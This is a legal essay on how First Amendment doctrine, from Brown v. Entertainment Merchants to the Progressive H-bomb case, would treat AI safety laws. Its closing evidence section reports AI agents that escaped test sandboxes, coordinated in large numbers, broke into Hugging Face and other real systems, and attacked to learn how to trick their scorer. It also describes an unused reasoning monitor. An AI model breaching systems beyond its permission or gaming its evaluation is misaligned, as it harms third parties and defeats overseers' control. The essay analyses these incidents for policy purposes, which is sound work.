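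Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, applying strict scrutiny less mechanically than the majority and asking whether the law's harm to speech was out of proportion to its benefits. He cited long-term studies, randomized experiments, brain scans, surveys and literature reviews, and he listed articles on both sides in two appendixes. He admitted that, like most judges, he lacked the expertise to say which researchers were right. But the American Academy of Pediatrics, the American Psychological Association and other professional bodies had found a significant risk, and he would have deferred to an elected legislature that agreed with them. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented separately, arguing that the Constitution gives minors no right to receive speech without their parents' consent.

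Scalia reasoned that if Breyer could not say whether the studies were right, and Alito was not sure whether games differed from other media, the state had not met its burden. This is the decision's most important consequence for AI, because experts also disagree about catastrophic risks from AI. Breyer thought the legislature should choose when experts honestly disagree, while Scalia treated their disagreement as a reason to strike the law down. A state defending an AI law would therefore probably win under Breyer's approach and lose under Scalia's.

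When the Court decided the Colorado therapy case in 2026, Justices Elena Kagan and Sonia Sotomayor were the only members left from Scalia's majority. Roberts, Thomas and Alito, who had not joined his opinion, were also still on the Court. A state might therefore have some hope of a softer rule, though Roberts's vote in the medals case suggests that he accepts the causation requirement in general.

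### When a prediction is enough

California had taken its argument about predictive judgment from a long dispute over cable television. In 1992 Congress passed "must-carry" rules, which required cable systems with more than 12 channels to set aside up to a third of them for local broadcast stations. Congress feared that cable companies, which competed with those stations for viewers and advertisers, would otherwise drop them and that many would decline or close. The cable companies sued, and the Court held in 1994 that the rules were content-neutral and subject to intermediate scrutiny.

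The government won only after the Court sent the case back for more evidence. Four justices wrote in the 1994 decision that the government had to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rules would relieve them in a direct and material way. After another 18 months, the record ran to tens of thousands of pages, including material from three years of congressional hearings.

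The case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court as *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1997), and the Court upheld the rules by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that courts owe substantial deference to Congress's predictive judgments and need only check that Congress drew reasonable inferences from substantial evidence. A lower-court judge had pointed out that the number of broadcasters, their advertising revenue and their profits per station had all grown in the years without must-carry. Kennedy answered that it is Congress's job to weigh conflicting evidence, including conflicting economic predictions.

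Scalia distinguished the cable case by the type of law involved. That case had applied intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral rule, he wrote, and California's burden was much higher. He did not say that California's prediction was less reasonable than Congress's, or that psychology is less reliable than economics. So two legislatures could hear the same divided experts on AI and biological weapons and reach the same conclusion, and a court could still uphold one law and strike down the other because only one referred to the content of a model's answers.

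The 1997 decision still requires a good deal of evidence. Some stations had already gone bankrupt or cut back after cable systems dropped them, so Congress was predicting that a visible trend would continue, which is easier than predicting an event with no precedent. Justice John Paul Stevens, concurring, also tied the deference to laws meant to prevent the abuse of monopoly power, and a developer could argue that it does not extend far beyond economic regulation. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, in a dissent joined by Scalia and two other justices, accepted that Congress deserves deference but insisted that judges have an independent duty to examine the government's case.

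Deference also depends on who makes the prediction. Kennedy gave Congress more deference than courts give an administrative agency, partly because Congress is better equipped than judges to gather and weigh large amounts of data. An agency order restricting a model would therefore get less deference than an act of Congress. A state legislature could claim the same skill at gathering evidence, but Kennedy cited Congress's role in setting nationwide policy. SB 53's statement that advanced AI is a "concern" is also much weaker evidence than Congress's three years of hearings.

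### Three meanings of "actual problem"

Scalia did not define "actual problem", and a court hearing an AI case could read the phrase in at least three ways. It could require that the harm has already occurred, that it is imminent, or that the danger has been demonstrated even if nobody has been hurt yet.

The requirement of past harm has some support in the case law. In the cable pornography case, the justices asked how many homes the leaks had reached. In *Federal Election Commission v. Ted Cruz for Senate* (2022), the Court struck down a limit on using donations received after an election to repay a candidate's loans to his own campaign. The government could not point to any case of such repayments causing corruption, although most states had no such limit. The absence of cases was informative there because corruption had had many years to occur. Frontier models are new, and a clean record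 over a few years in which their abilities were changing quickly is much weaker evidence about the next model.

The requirement of imminence comes from other parts of free speech law. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state can punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. Judges considering orders to stop a publication also ask how immediate the danger is, although in 1979 one judge let the gravity of a danger make up for its low probability. In *Brown*, Scalia mentioned the *Brandenburg* rule only as an example of a category of unprotected speech, and he did not make imminence part of strict scrutiny. The reason for the rule also applies poorly to weapons advice. Other people have time to argue against a speaker who urges a crowd to riot next year, but argument cannot take a method for making a toxin away from someone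 who already has it.

That leaves demonstrated danger, which best fits what Scalia asked for. He wanted proof that violent games cause aggression in minors, which good experiments could supply in principle, rather than proof that a particular child had played a game and then hurt someone. Four justices took a similar view in *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), which upheld a Tennessee ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place. They wrote that legislatures may respond to threats to elections before the damage occurs, but they limited this lighter burden of proof to speech that interferes with voting itself. The Court's 2010 decision on aid to terrorist groups also accepted a preventive law, but it deferred to the federal government on national security, and a state may not receive that deference.

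In *Nixon v. Shrink Missouri Government PAC* (2000), the Court wrote that a government needs more evidence when its justification is novel and less when it is plausible. That case concerned limits on campaign donations, which get less than strict scrutiny, so a court might not apply the idea to a safeguard duty. If it did, the government would need more evidence that software could help cause a pandemic, because that claim is new. It would need less evidence that some people would cause one if they could, because that claim is familiar and plausible. In the 1990s, for example, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make anthrax weapons and failed.

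### The first catastrophe

Advocates of preventive regulation object that if courts require proof of past harm, no government could lawfully act to prevent a first catastrophe. Mark and Scher observe that governments usually regulate after a disaster. The United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon, and Congress passed its main financial reforms after the 2008 crisis had pushed unemployment to 10 percent. Mark and Scher argue that regulating misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) only after a disaster may be too late.

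The objection is a good reason for courts to reject a strict requirement of past harm, but it does not show that strict scrutiny makes prevention impossible. A state can separately prove that some people want to cause mass death, that lack of knowledge or skill has stopped them, and that a particular model supplies what they lack. Proving these points requires tests of the model and a study of past attempts, not a catastrophe. The state would lose if the evidence for any point were too weak or too evenly balanced.

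Accepting the size of a predicted disaster in place of proof also carries a risk, because legislators could then restrict almost any speech by predicting a large enough disaster. Scalia recounted a long history of such alarms about dime novels, films, radio dramas and comic books. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham told a Senate subcommittee that no home was secure while crime comics existed. Barthold uses the same history to predict that fears about AI will eventually look overblown.

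That history is a better argument against some AI laws than others. Critics of comic books feared that stories would corrupt children's characters, and a law against emotionally manipulative chatbots rests on a similar fear about influence. A safeguard against weapons advice instead rests on the claim that a model gives technical ability to someone who already has the motive. Past panics do not settle whether that claim is true, so a judge would have to look at the tests.

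### The user who commits the crime

Weapons advice from a chatbot causes harm only if someone acts on it. A developer would argue that this person's crime breaks the causal link between its model and the harm, and that the state should punish the criminal.

Two Supreme Court decisions support the developer. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), a radio host broadcast a phone call that someone else had illegally recorded. The Court refused to let the government punish a law-abiding speaker to deter other people's crimes, at least where the information was true and of public concern. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a ban on computer-generated images that appeared to show children in sexual situations but involved no real child. The government argued that abusers might use the images to seduce children, but the Court replied that this harm depended on later crimes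 whose likelihood nobody had measured.

But the justices did not treat every human choice as ruling out direct causation. If a child hits a classmate after playing a violent game, the blow is the child's own act. If that had been enough to defeat the law, Scalia could have rejected it without examining any studies. Proof of a "direct" cause therefore seems to mean strong proof that speech contributes to the harm, even if someone else's choice is also involved.

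Instructions can also be easier to connect to a crime than stories are. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed in detail. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. An AI company that tries to refuse requests for criminal instructions has no similar intent, so the ruling gives more support to a law against models designed for criminals than to a general duty on all developers.

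To prove that a model's weapons advice caused an attack, investigators would need to show that the model supplied a step the attacker could not have managed otherwise. The attacker's use of a chatbot would prove very little by itself. Barthold makes this point about suicides, noting that when very many people use chatbots, some will kill themselves soon after using one even if the chatbot had nothing to do with it.

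This difficulty shrinks as models do more of the work themselves. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network at a user's request, the user intended the attack but the model carried it out. The causal case is simplest when the agent breaks in without being asked, because no human wrongdoer then stands between the model and the harm.

### Proof for each of the four duties

The publication duty looks weakest under *Brown* if the state names the catastrophe itself as the problem, because publishing a safety plan does not directly prevent one. The state could instead say the problem is that officials and the public do not know what dangers developers have found in their own models. That problem exists now, and the state can prove it without predicting a disaster. But legislators should write this aim into the statute. In the cable case, Kennedy rejected attempts by both sides to recast Congress's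 interests in forms that were easier to prove, because Congress had stated its interests itself.

A testing duty will probably get intermediate scrutiny, or no First Amendment scrutiny at all, so a reasonable prediction backed by substantial evidence should be enough to uphold it. Testing also produces the kind of evidence that *Brown* requires. A legislature that required tests first, and restricted models only if the results were bad, would have a much stronger record for defending those restrictions.

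A law requiring safeguards against weapons advice in model outputs faces the full burden of *Brown*. The state would have to show that models materially increase what an attacker can do, and that the rule covers the dangerous answers without blocking too many harmless ones. Contested studies would not be enough if a court followed Scalia's opinion. A law requiring safeguards that stop AI agents from attacking networks needs less proof because it is easier to defend as content-neutral.

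Even if a court deferred to the government's prediction of harm, it would still have to decide whether that prediction justified the burden of a release restriction. The must-carry rules survived partly because they burdened cable companies so little. 94.5 percent of cable systems did not have to drop any programming, and operators nationwide kept 99.8 percent of what they had carried before. A ban on releasing a model would be a far heavier burden.

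## United States v. The Progressive: restraint before a catastrophe has happened

A release restriction stops a developer from publishing a model that has not yet harmed anyone. American courts have very rarely let the government stop a publication before it causes harm. The closest precedent dates from 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin forbade *The Progressive*, a political magazine, to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works.

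In February 1979 the editors sent the article, by the freelance writer Howard Morland, to the Department of Energy to check its technical details. Officials replied that a significant part of the text was Restricted Data, a category of secret information defined by the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless the government has removed it from the category, so information can be secret even if a private citizen worked it out. The Act prohibits disclosing such data with reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and it lets the government ask a judge for an injunction. The department offered to help rewrite the secret passages, but the magazine refused, and the government sued on March 8.

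### The judge's reasoning

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren decided the case on affidavits (sworn written statements). The Secretary of State wrote that publishing the article would spread hydrogen bombs to more countries and irreparably damage national security. The Secretary of Defense wrote that the spread would lead to the use or threat of such weapons. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the first atomic bombs, said the article's design did not appear in the public literature and that he did not believe scientists outside the government's weapons programmes knew it.

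The defendants answered that any diligent reader could find the same facts. *The Progressive* later printed extracts from the statements as *The United States vs. The Progressive*. In one, an expert said the basic secret took up eleven lines of the manuscript. Another suggested that many competent scientists could derive it from public documents. Warren considered appointing a neutral panel but decided that it would only add more opinions. He admitted that wise and patriotic people could hold "diametrically opposite opinions" on the dispute. He ruled for the government, although that admission would have counted heavily against it under the evidence rule in *Brown*.

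Judge Warren did not think the article would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, because that takes heavy industry and a team of skilled scientists. But he found that it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner by steering it away from dead ends. As an example, he noted that in the late 1930s French physicists did not fully account for neutrons from one fission setting off further fissions, and that no nuclear physicist noticed the error for about a year. Claims that an AI model could help someone make a pathogen are similar, in that the attacker would still need a laboratory but the model may help him avoid mistakes that would otherwise have stopped him.

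Warren's opinion centres on what he called the "disparity of risk". He reasoned that people can overthrow a dictator, repeal a bad law or correct a judge's error, but cannot undo a mistake that kills. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, while wrongly ruling against the government could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

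The point about irreversible error is sound, but it leaves out how likely the error is. Warren partly recognized this when he wrote that only time could show whether the choice was really so stark.

### Near and the Pentagon Papers

The standard for prior restraints starts with *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota law let judges shut down "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers, and one judge closed a Minneapolis paper that accused local officials of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court reversed 5–4. It held that the normal remedy for a harmful publication is punishment afterwards, but left room for restraint in exceptional cases, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

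In 1971 the government tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions on Vietnam. Six justices ruled for the newspapers in *New York Times v. United States*, but the Court agreed only that any prior restraint is presumed invalid and that the government had not overcome that heavy presumption. Lower courts have mostly taken their standard from Justice Potter Stewart, who wrote, joined by Justice Byron White, that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Justice William Brennan demanded proof that publication would cause an event like the loss of a troopship already at sea, though he allowed that the power of modern weapons might justify suppressing information that would set off a nuclear holocaust.

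Judge Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers on three grounds. They were historical, the government had shown little beyond possible embarrassment, and no statute had authorized an injunction. The last ground matters most for AI, because Justice White had also stressed the lack of congressional authorization in the Pentagon Papers case. The Atomic Energy Act, read literally, already covers a chatbot's account of how to build a nuclear weapon, since its definition of restricted data doesn't depend on who produced the data. Congress has passed nothing as sweeping for pathogens. The Federation of American Scientists raised that gap in its brief to Warren, warning that recombinant DNA technology, then new, might someday reveal means of destruction that nobody ought to publish.

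The opinion is weaker on immediacy. Warren said the government had met Stewart's test, but Stewart had written "surely" and Warren's legal conclusions refer to a "likelihood" of injury. Warren counted the speeding up of other countries' weapons programmes as immediate damage, though any explosion would come years later, and only if a foreign government chose to cause one. On that reading, publishing a model that gave real help with biological weapons could meet the standard on the day of release, though it probably could not on Brennan's stricter reading.

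### How the restraint ended

The order bound only the magazine and its staff. In a June 1979 talk archived by Minnesota's public radio network (MPR, 1979), the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, said that a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter who had never contacted the magazine spent a week in public libraries and published his own article on thermonuclear weapons. The injunction barred Knoll from saying whether the article was accurate. *Scientific American* also ran a piece on the subject during the litigation, according to a media textbook from Macmillan.

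In September the *Madison Press Connection*, a small Wisconsin newspaper, printed a letter from an amateur researcher, Chuck Hansen, that described the design. The government then dropped the case. The restraint lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. MTSU's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc.* records that the article appeared in the magazine's November issue. No appeals court ruled on Warren's reasoning, so it does not bind other judges.

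There is no public evidence that any country built a hydrogen bomb with Morland's help. That doesn't prove the judge wrong, because he predicted only a higher risk, and a small risk usually doesn't lead to harm. But the precedent rests on a prediction that nobody has been able to check.

### Discounting a disaster by its improbability

Warren weighed the size of a harm without saying how probable it had to be. An earlier Supreme Court case, *Dennis v. United States* (1951), had offered a formula that accounts for both. The Court upheld the convictions of eleven Communist Party leaders for conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government, though nobody had shown that a revolution was near. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for four justices, said the government need not wait until the plotters were about to strike. He adopted the test Judge Learned Hand had used in the court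 of appeals: whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies the restriction on speech needed to avoid it.

The government may restrict speech when the probability of the harm multiplied by its gravity is greater than the value of the lost speech. Timing is not a separate factor, so a distant danger can justify a restriction if it is grave enough.

*Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) made imminence decisive in cases about advocacy. Ohio had convicted a Ku Klux Klan leader over a filmed speech that hinted at revenge against the government. The Court reversed the conviction because the state's law punished advocacy even when no lawless action was imminent. Four years later, it applied the rule to a protester who had talked of taking the street "later", and held that a threat to act at some indefinite time was not enough to convict him. The Court never formally overruled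 *Dennis*, but *Brandenburg* has replaced it as the test for advocacy.

A hypothetical example shows how much the two tests differ. Suppose a model's instructions for making a pathogen have a one in 10,000 chance of leading, some years later, to an epidemic that kills 10 million people. Suppose also that a man urging an armed crowd to attack a bystander has a 95 percent chance of getting the bystander killed within minutes. For simplicity, assume a court treats the loss of either piece of speech as a harm equal to ten deaths.

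| | Pathogen instructions | Speech to the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if the harm happens | 10,000,000 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.01% | 95% |
| Expected deaths (P × G) | 1,000 | 0.95 |
| Hand's formula (B = 10) | Government may restrict | Government may not |
| Imminence test | Government may not restrict | Government may |

In practice a judge using the formula would stop the man too, because a call to violence has so little value that B would be close to zero. The result for the instructions depends heavily on P. With 10 million possible deaths, the formula permits a restriction at any probability above one in a million. If officials predict the death of all eight billion people, the threshold drops to about one in 800 million. No experiment could show a judge whether the true probability is above or below that.

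P should also include only the risk that the restriction would remove. If the attacker would have found the same instructions elsewhere in 99 cases out of 100, the expected benefit of a ban falls from 1,000 lives to ten, which is only enough to break even. The Hansen letter similarly weakened the case for restraining *The Progressive*.

Hand's formula still applies to prior restraints. In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), the Supreme Court used his words to review an order that stopped reporters from publishing a murder suspect's confession before his trial. It also asked whether other measures would have protected the trial and whether the order would have worked. The Court struck down the order, partly because the murders had happened in a town of 850 people, where rumours would spread anyway. A government that wanted to block the release of a model could invoke the same formula,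 but it would have to answer the same practical questions with much better evidence than the guesses in the table.

*Brandenburg*'s requirement of imminent lawless action is a rule about advocacy, and the Court did not impose it in *Nebraska Press* seven years later. The Bet On It blog post *LLMs and SCOTUS* argues that once a court treats AI output as speech, nearly all AI regulation becomes illegal because the danger is not imminent. This stretches the rule to cover technical instructions and the actions of AI agents. A reader also replied below the post that most proposed rules, such as those on safety testing, concern conduct.

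### Precaution and free speech

The precautionary principle in environmental law, as governments stated it at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer compared this principle with free speech law in *Is It Better to Be Safe than Sorry?* (2009). American speech law largely takes the opposite approach. Regulators may often restrict a chemical because of a plausible but unproven risk, but they must usually produce strong proof before restricting speech, and the public bears the risk in the meantime.

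Schauer had explained the reasoning behind this in an earlier article, *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978). Courts make mistakes, so any rule will sometimes punish harmless speech and sometimes spare harmful speech. Preferring rules that spare too much makes sense only if wrongly suppressing speech is the worse mistake. Warren made the same comparison when he wrote of a disparity of risk, but he favored restraint because the speech he might wrongly allow concerned a hydrogen bomb. The dispute over AI also depends on whether wrongly suppressing speech is the worse mistake, which is much harder to accept for instructions that could help kill millions of people than for pamphlets.

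Vincent Blasi had already defended the ordinary rule in *The Pathological Perspective and the First Amendment* (1985). He argued that judges should design free speech doctrine for the worst periods, when fear is high and officials are most tempted to silence dissent. Officials' predictions of disaster are least reliable in those periods, so a rule that defers to them will fail when people most need it. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein objects to the precautionary principle because precautions carry risks of their own. Holding back a capable model might delay a vaccine or leave a hospital with security flaws that the model would have found, so a cautious judge would weigh the risks of delay as well as those of release.

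Eugene Volokh proposed a narrower solution in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005). He would generally protect speech that happens to help criminals, with an exception for speech that helps with extraordinarily serious harms, such as nuclear or biological attacks. This exception answers much of Blasi's worry because it covers only practical help with a few kinds of weapon, and citizens can criticize any government policy without giving such help. Because it is so narrow, it would do little for a law aimed at vaguer dangers, such as manipulation by chatbots.

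### Approval before release

The Wisconsin injunction applied to one article, while an approval rule like those in pending bills would apply to every covered model, including harmless ones. Licensing is the oldest form of prior restraint, and England licensed printing presses until 1695. If weights or outputs are speech, requiring an official's permission to release a model fits the definition of prior restraint well.

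Mark and Scher expect courts to permit such a licence if it has proper procedures, but they think a law that classified AI research would be harder to defend. They compare that law to the Atomic Energy Act and call it a "classic" prior restraint, so the government would have to meet the test from the Pentagon Papers case.

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights, unlike source code, mainly instruct a machine. A court that agreed might also find no prior restraint at all. Courts have allowed some controls on software tools. In *Matthew Green v. DOJ* (2024), a federal appeals court rejected a claim that the copyright law in the DeCSS case was, on its face, a prior restraint.

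The other safety duties mostly avoid the prior restraint problem. Requiring a developer to publish a safety plan or run a test doesn't delay speech unless release depends on it. A ban on weapons advice that the state enforces with fines imposes liability after the speech occurs, as a libel judgment does. The ban would become a prior restraint if an official had to approve the developer's refusal rules before the model could answer anyone.

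The main precedent on licensing speech is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film at a Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors, and the state prosecuted him even though it conceded that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the scheme lacked basic safeguards. It held that the censor, rather than the exhibitor, must go to court and must prove that the film is unprotected. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and fixed in advance, and the court must decide promptly. In 1971 the justices read similar limits into a customs law on obscene imports, giving officials 14 days to start a case and the courts 60 days to finish it.

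These safeguards fit badly with the systems Mark and Scher take as models. Aircraft makers and drug companies have to prove their products are safe, and if the tests are inconclusive, the product stays off the market. Under *Freedman*, the government would have to prove the danger, so inconclusive tests would not block release. The developer also holds most of the evidence, so the government would need test results before the developer applied in order to meet its burden within a few weeks. A release restriction would therefore probably depend on a separate testing duty.

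A content-neutral licensing scheme faces lighter requirements. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which concerned permits for large events in city parks, the Court held that such a scheme does not need *Freedman*'s procedures, because officials are not judging what anyone says. It still needs standards clear enough to guide officials and let a court review their decisions. An approval rule based on the security of a model's weights might qualify as content-neutral, but one based on what the model can explain probably would not.

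The federal government's current practice would be hard to defend even under the lighter rule. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system and points out that the administration has not released the framework behind it. Without that framework, a court cannot check whether a refusal followed the government's standards. Cato's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written after the administration had used export controls against a leading AI company, argues that the executive can penalize a developer without a specific statute, fixed rules or published reasons.

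### Licensing weights as if they were speech

Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad. They can also restrict online publication, because people abroad can download what is posted. In the 1990s the government required such a licence from Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. He sued, and a federal district court held that the scheme was a prior restraint without the necessary safeguards. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a new ruling. The dispute left no binding precedent on whether officials may require a licence to export software.

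Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that nobody knows whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. His reasons, as summarized in Dog Shirt Daily's newsletter *A Great Molasses Flood Update*, are that export controls are the government's only realistic tool at present and let it restrict models with few checks. If a developer sued and won, the government would lose its near-term power over releases, and Congress might lose interest in writing a better law. If the government won, it would keep a power that could damage the whole AI industry.

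Designing for the possibility that weights are speech makes sense because, if courts decide that they are, they would probably strike down a scheme without safeguards at once, along with every restriction under it. If courts instead decide that weights are not speech, the safeguards will only have slowed the government somewhat and added some paperwork. Mandatory deadlines and court review would also protect developers from an official who wanted to punish a company for its politics.

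Even when a licensing scheme follows proper procedures, officials need a constitutionally valid reason to refuse a licence. Maryland's censors could lawfully block only films that the First Amendment did not protect. If weights are speech, an official could refuse to license them only on grounds that would survive strict scrutiny or the test from the Pentagon Papers case. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, likewise describes recent rulings as leaving a narrow path for federal regulation of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

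The case for at least a short hold is stronger for model weights than it was for Morland's article. A developer loses control of weights once it publishes them (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*), and no later penalty can recover them. A hold of a few weeks, ending in a judge's decision, would do the public little harm and give the government time to bring evidence. But it would lose most of its value if another developer, perhaps abroad, published an equally capable model in the meantime, as the *Press Connection* published the bomb's design while Morland's article was held back.

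## The evidence available in 2026 on cyber, biological and loss-of-control harms

A legislature defending an AI safety law at the end of 2026 could give a court incident reports, a randomized laboratory trial and developers' published assessments of their own models, whereas Judge Warren had to rule on sworn predictions about what a magazine article might lead to. This evidence is much stronger for some harms than for others. AI agents have already broken into real companies' computer systems without anyone telling them to, but no published study shows that a model lets an amateur make a dangerous virus.

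### Cyberattacks

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents that used software tools to carry out tasks step by step, inside sandboxes meant to isolate them from the outside world. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, obtained some private data and gained credentials to the company's messaging platform. They also attacked OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI noticed the activity on July 19, linked it to the Hugging Face attack the next day and disclosed its role on July 21. It reported no effect on its customers' data.

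METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behavior with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them.

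This is the best evidence a state has of an actual problem and a direct causal link. The harm has already happened, and no user asked for it. But nothing in the published accounts comes close to meeting SB 53's definition of a catastrophe. A state that named catastrophe as its problem would be asking the court to infer one from a much smaller intrusion. It would do better to name a problem it can prove, which is that developers can lose track of agents able to break into other people's computers.

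A court would also ask who is vouching for these facts. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, so proof of the breach does not depend on OpenAI's word. The explanation of why it happened depends much more on OpenAI, because the three outside investigators spent six days at the company and worked from about 1,300 transcripts that it supplied. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI also limited the dates they could examine. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and the agreement excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from their review. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they described as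 often unreliable. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and it acknowledged considering, while drafting, whether the report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. An expert witness would face hard questions about these limits, but most of them would lead investigators to understate what went wrong, so they do little to help a developer.

A challenger's better argument is that people caused the breach. OpenAI ran the tests without the full safeguards it uses for customers. In later measurements on the same evaluation, the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure fell by as much as a hundredfold or more once the model had ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company believes the system's current version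 would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI had also missed warning signs weeks earlier (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

The agents still carried out the attack, so these failures do not break the causal link, but they do affect which laws the evidence supports. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI had not released, so a restriction on releases would not have prevented the attack. Rules on how developers contain and monitor their tests would have addressed the failure directly. However, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a bill introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure covers only incidents outside structured testing, so it might not cover this breach.

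OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, models gained access to the real systems of three organizations. One model extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran during the hour or so it was available. A third scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.

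Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Developers run so many tests that a failure this rare will happen again, though a challenger would call the rate negligible. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions and might never have learned of them without its review. That gives a state good evidence for a duty to report incidents.

Anthropic blamed the test setup. Its instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, states that a malfunction "directly caused" the unauthorized access. Those words would help a state in a case governed by *Brown*, but a judge should give them almost no weight because the entry contains AI-generated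 text and does not represent the OECD's official view.

All of these incidents happened during developers' tests. To defend a law aimed at criminals who ask a released model to attack someone, a state would need evidence of what such models do for their users, and it would depend more on measurements of capability. In its system card for Mythos 5, which reports the company's tests, Anthropic described the model as the most capable it had evaluated on cyber tasks. Simulated tests are fairly good evidence here, because an agent attacks a practice computer in much the same way as a real one. In July, agents moved from practice targets to real ones without any new training. The tests leave out the safeguards on the public version, which Anthropic says would have blocked the behavior in its three incidents. A state would therefore have to show that users can get around those safeguards, or that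 some developers would not adopt them without a law.

### Biological weapons

A court would have much less evidence about biological weapons. There is no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a weapons project, bought biological materials or released a pathogen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. The more immediate worry is that a person will use a model for help with a biological weapon. To prove that danger, a state has to show how much more that person could do with the model than with a search engine.

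The most direct test is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, access to a laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned about half to work with the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous exchanges. Nobody taught either group how to do the work. The tasks together modeled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks.

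| Novices who completed the core tasks | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption in planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The group with AI did slightly worse, but a difference of one person means very little. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

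The researchers then pooled the results from all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helped at all at about 86 percent. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, participants with AI were also more likely to reach that step.

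The 86 percent figure that a state would quote is the probability of any benefit, however small, and Scalia gave little weight to small effects in *Brown*. The interval is too wide for a developer to use the trial to prove that models are harmless, but under strict scrutiny the state bears the risk of that uncertainty. The forecasts in the table also weaken the state's case. Experts expected AI to more than double the success rate in an eight-week study, and a judge might reasonably question how well they can predict a pandemic.

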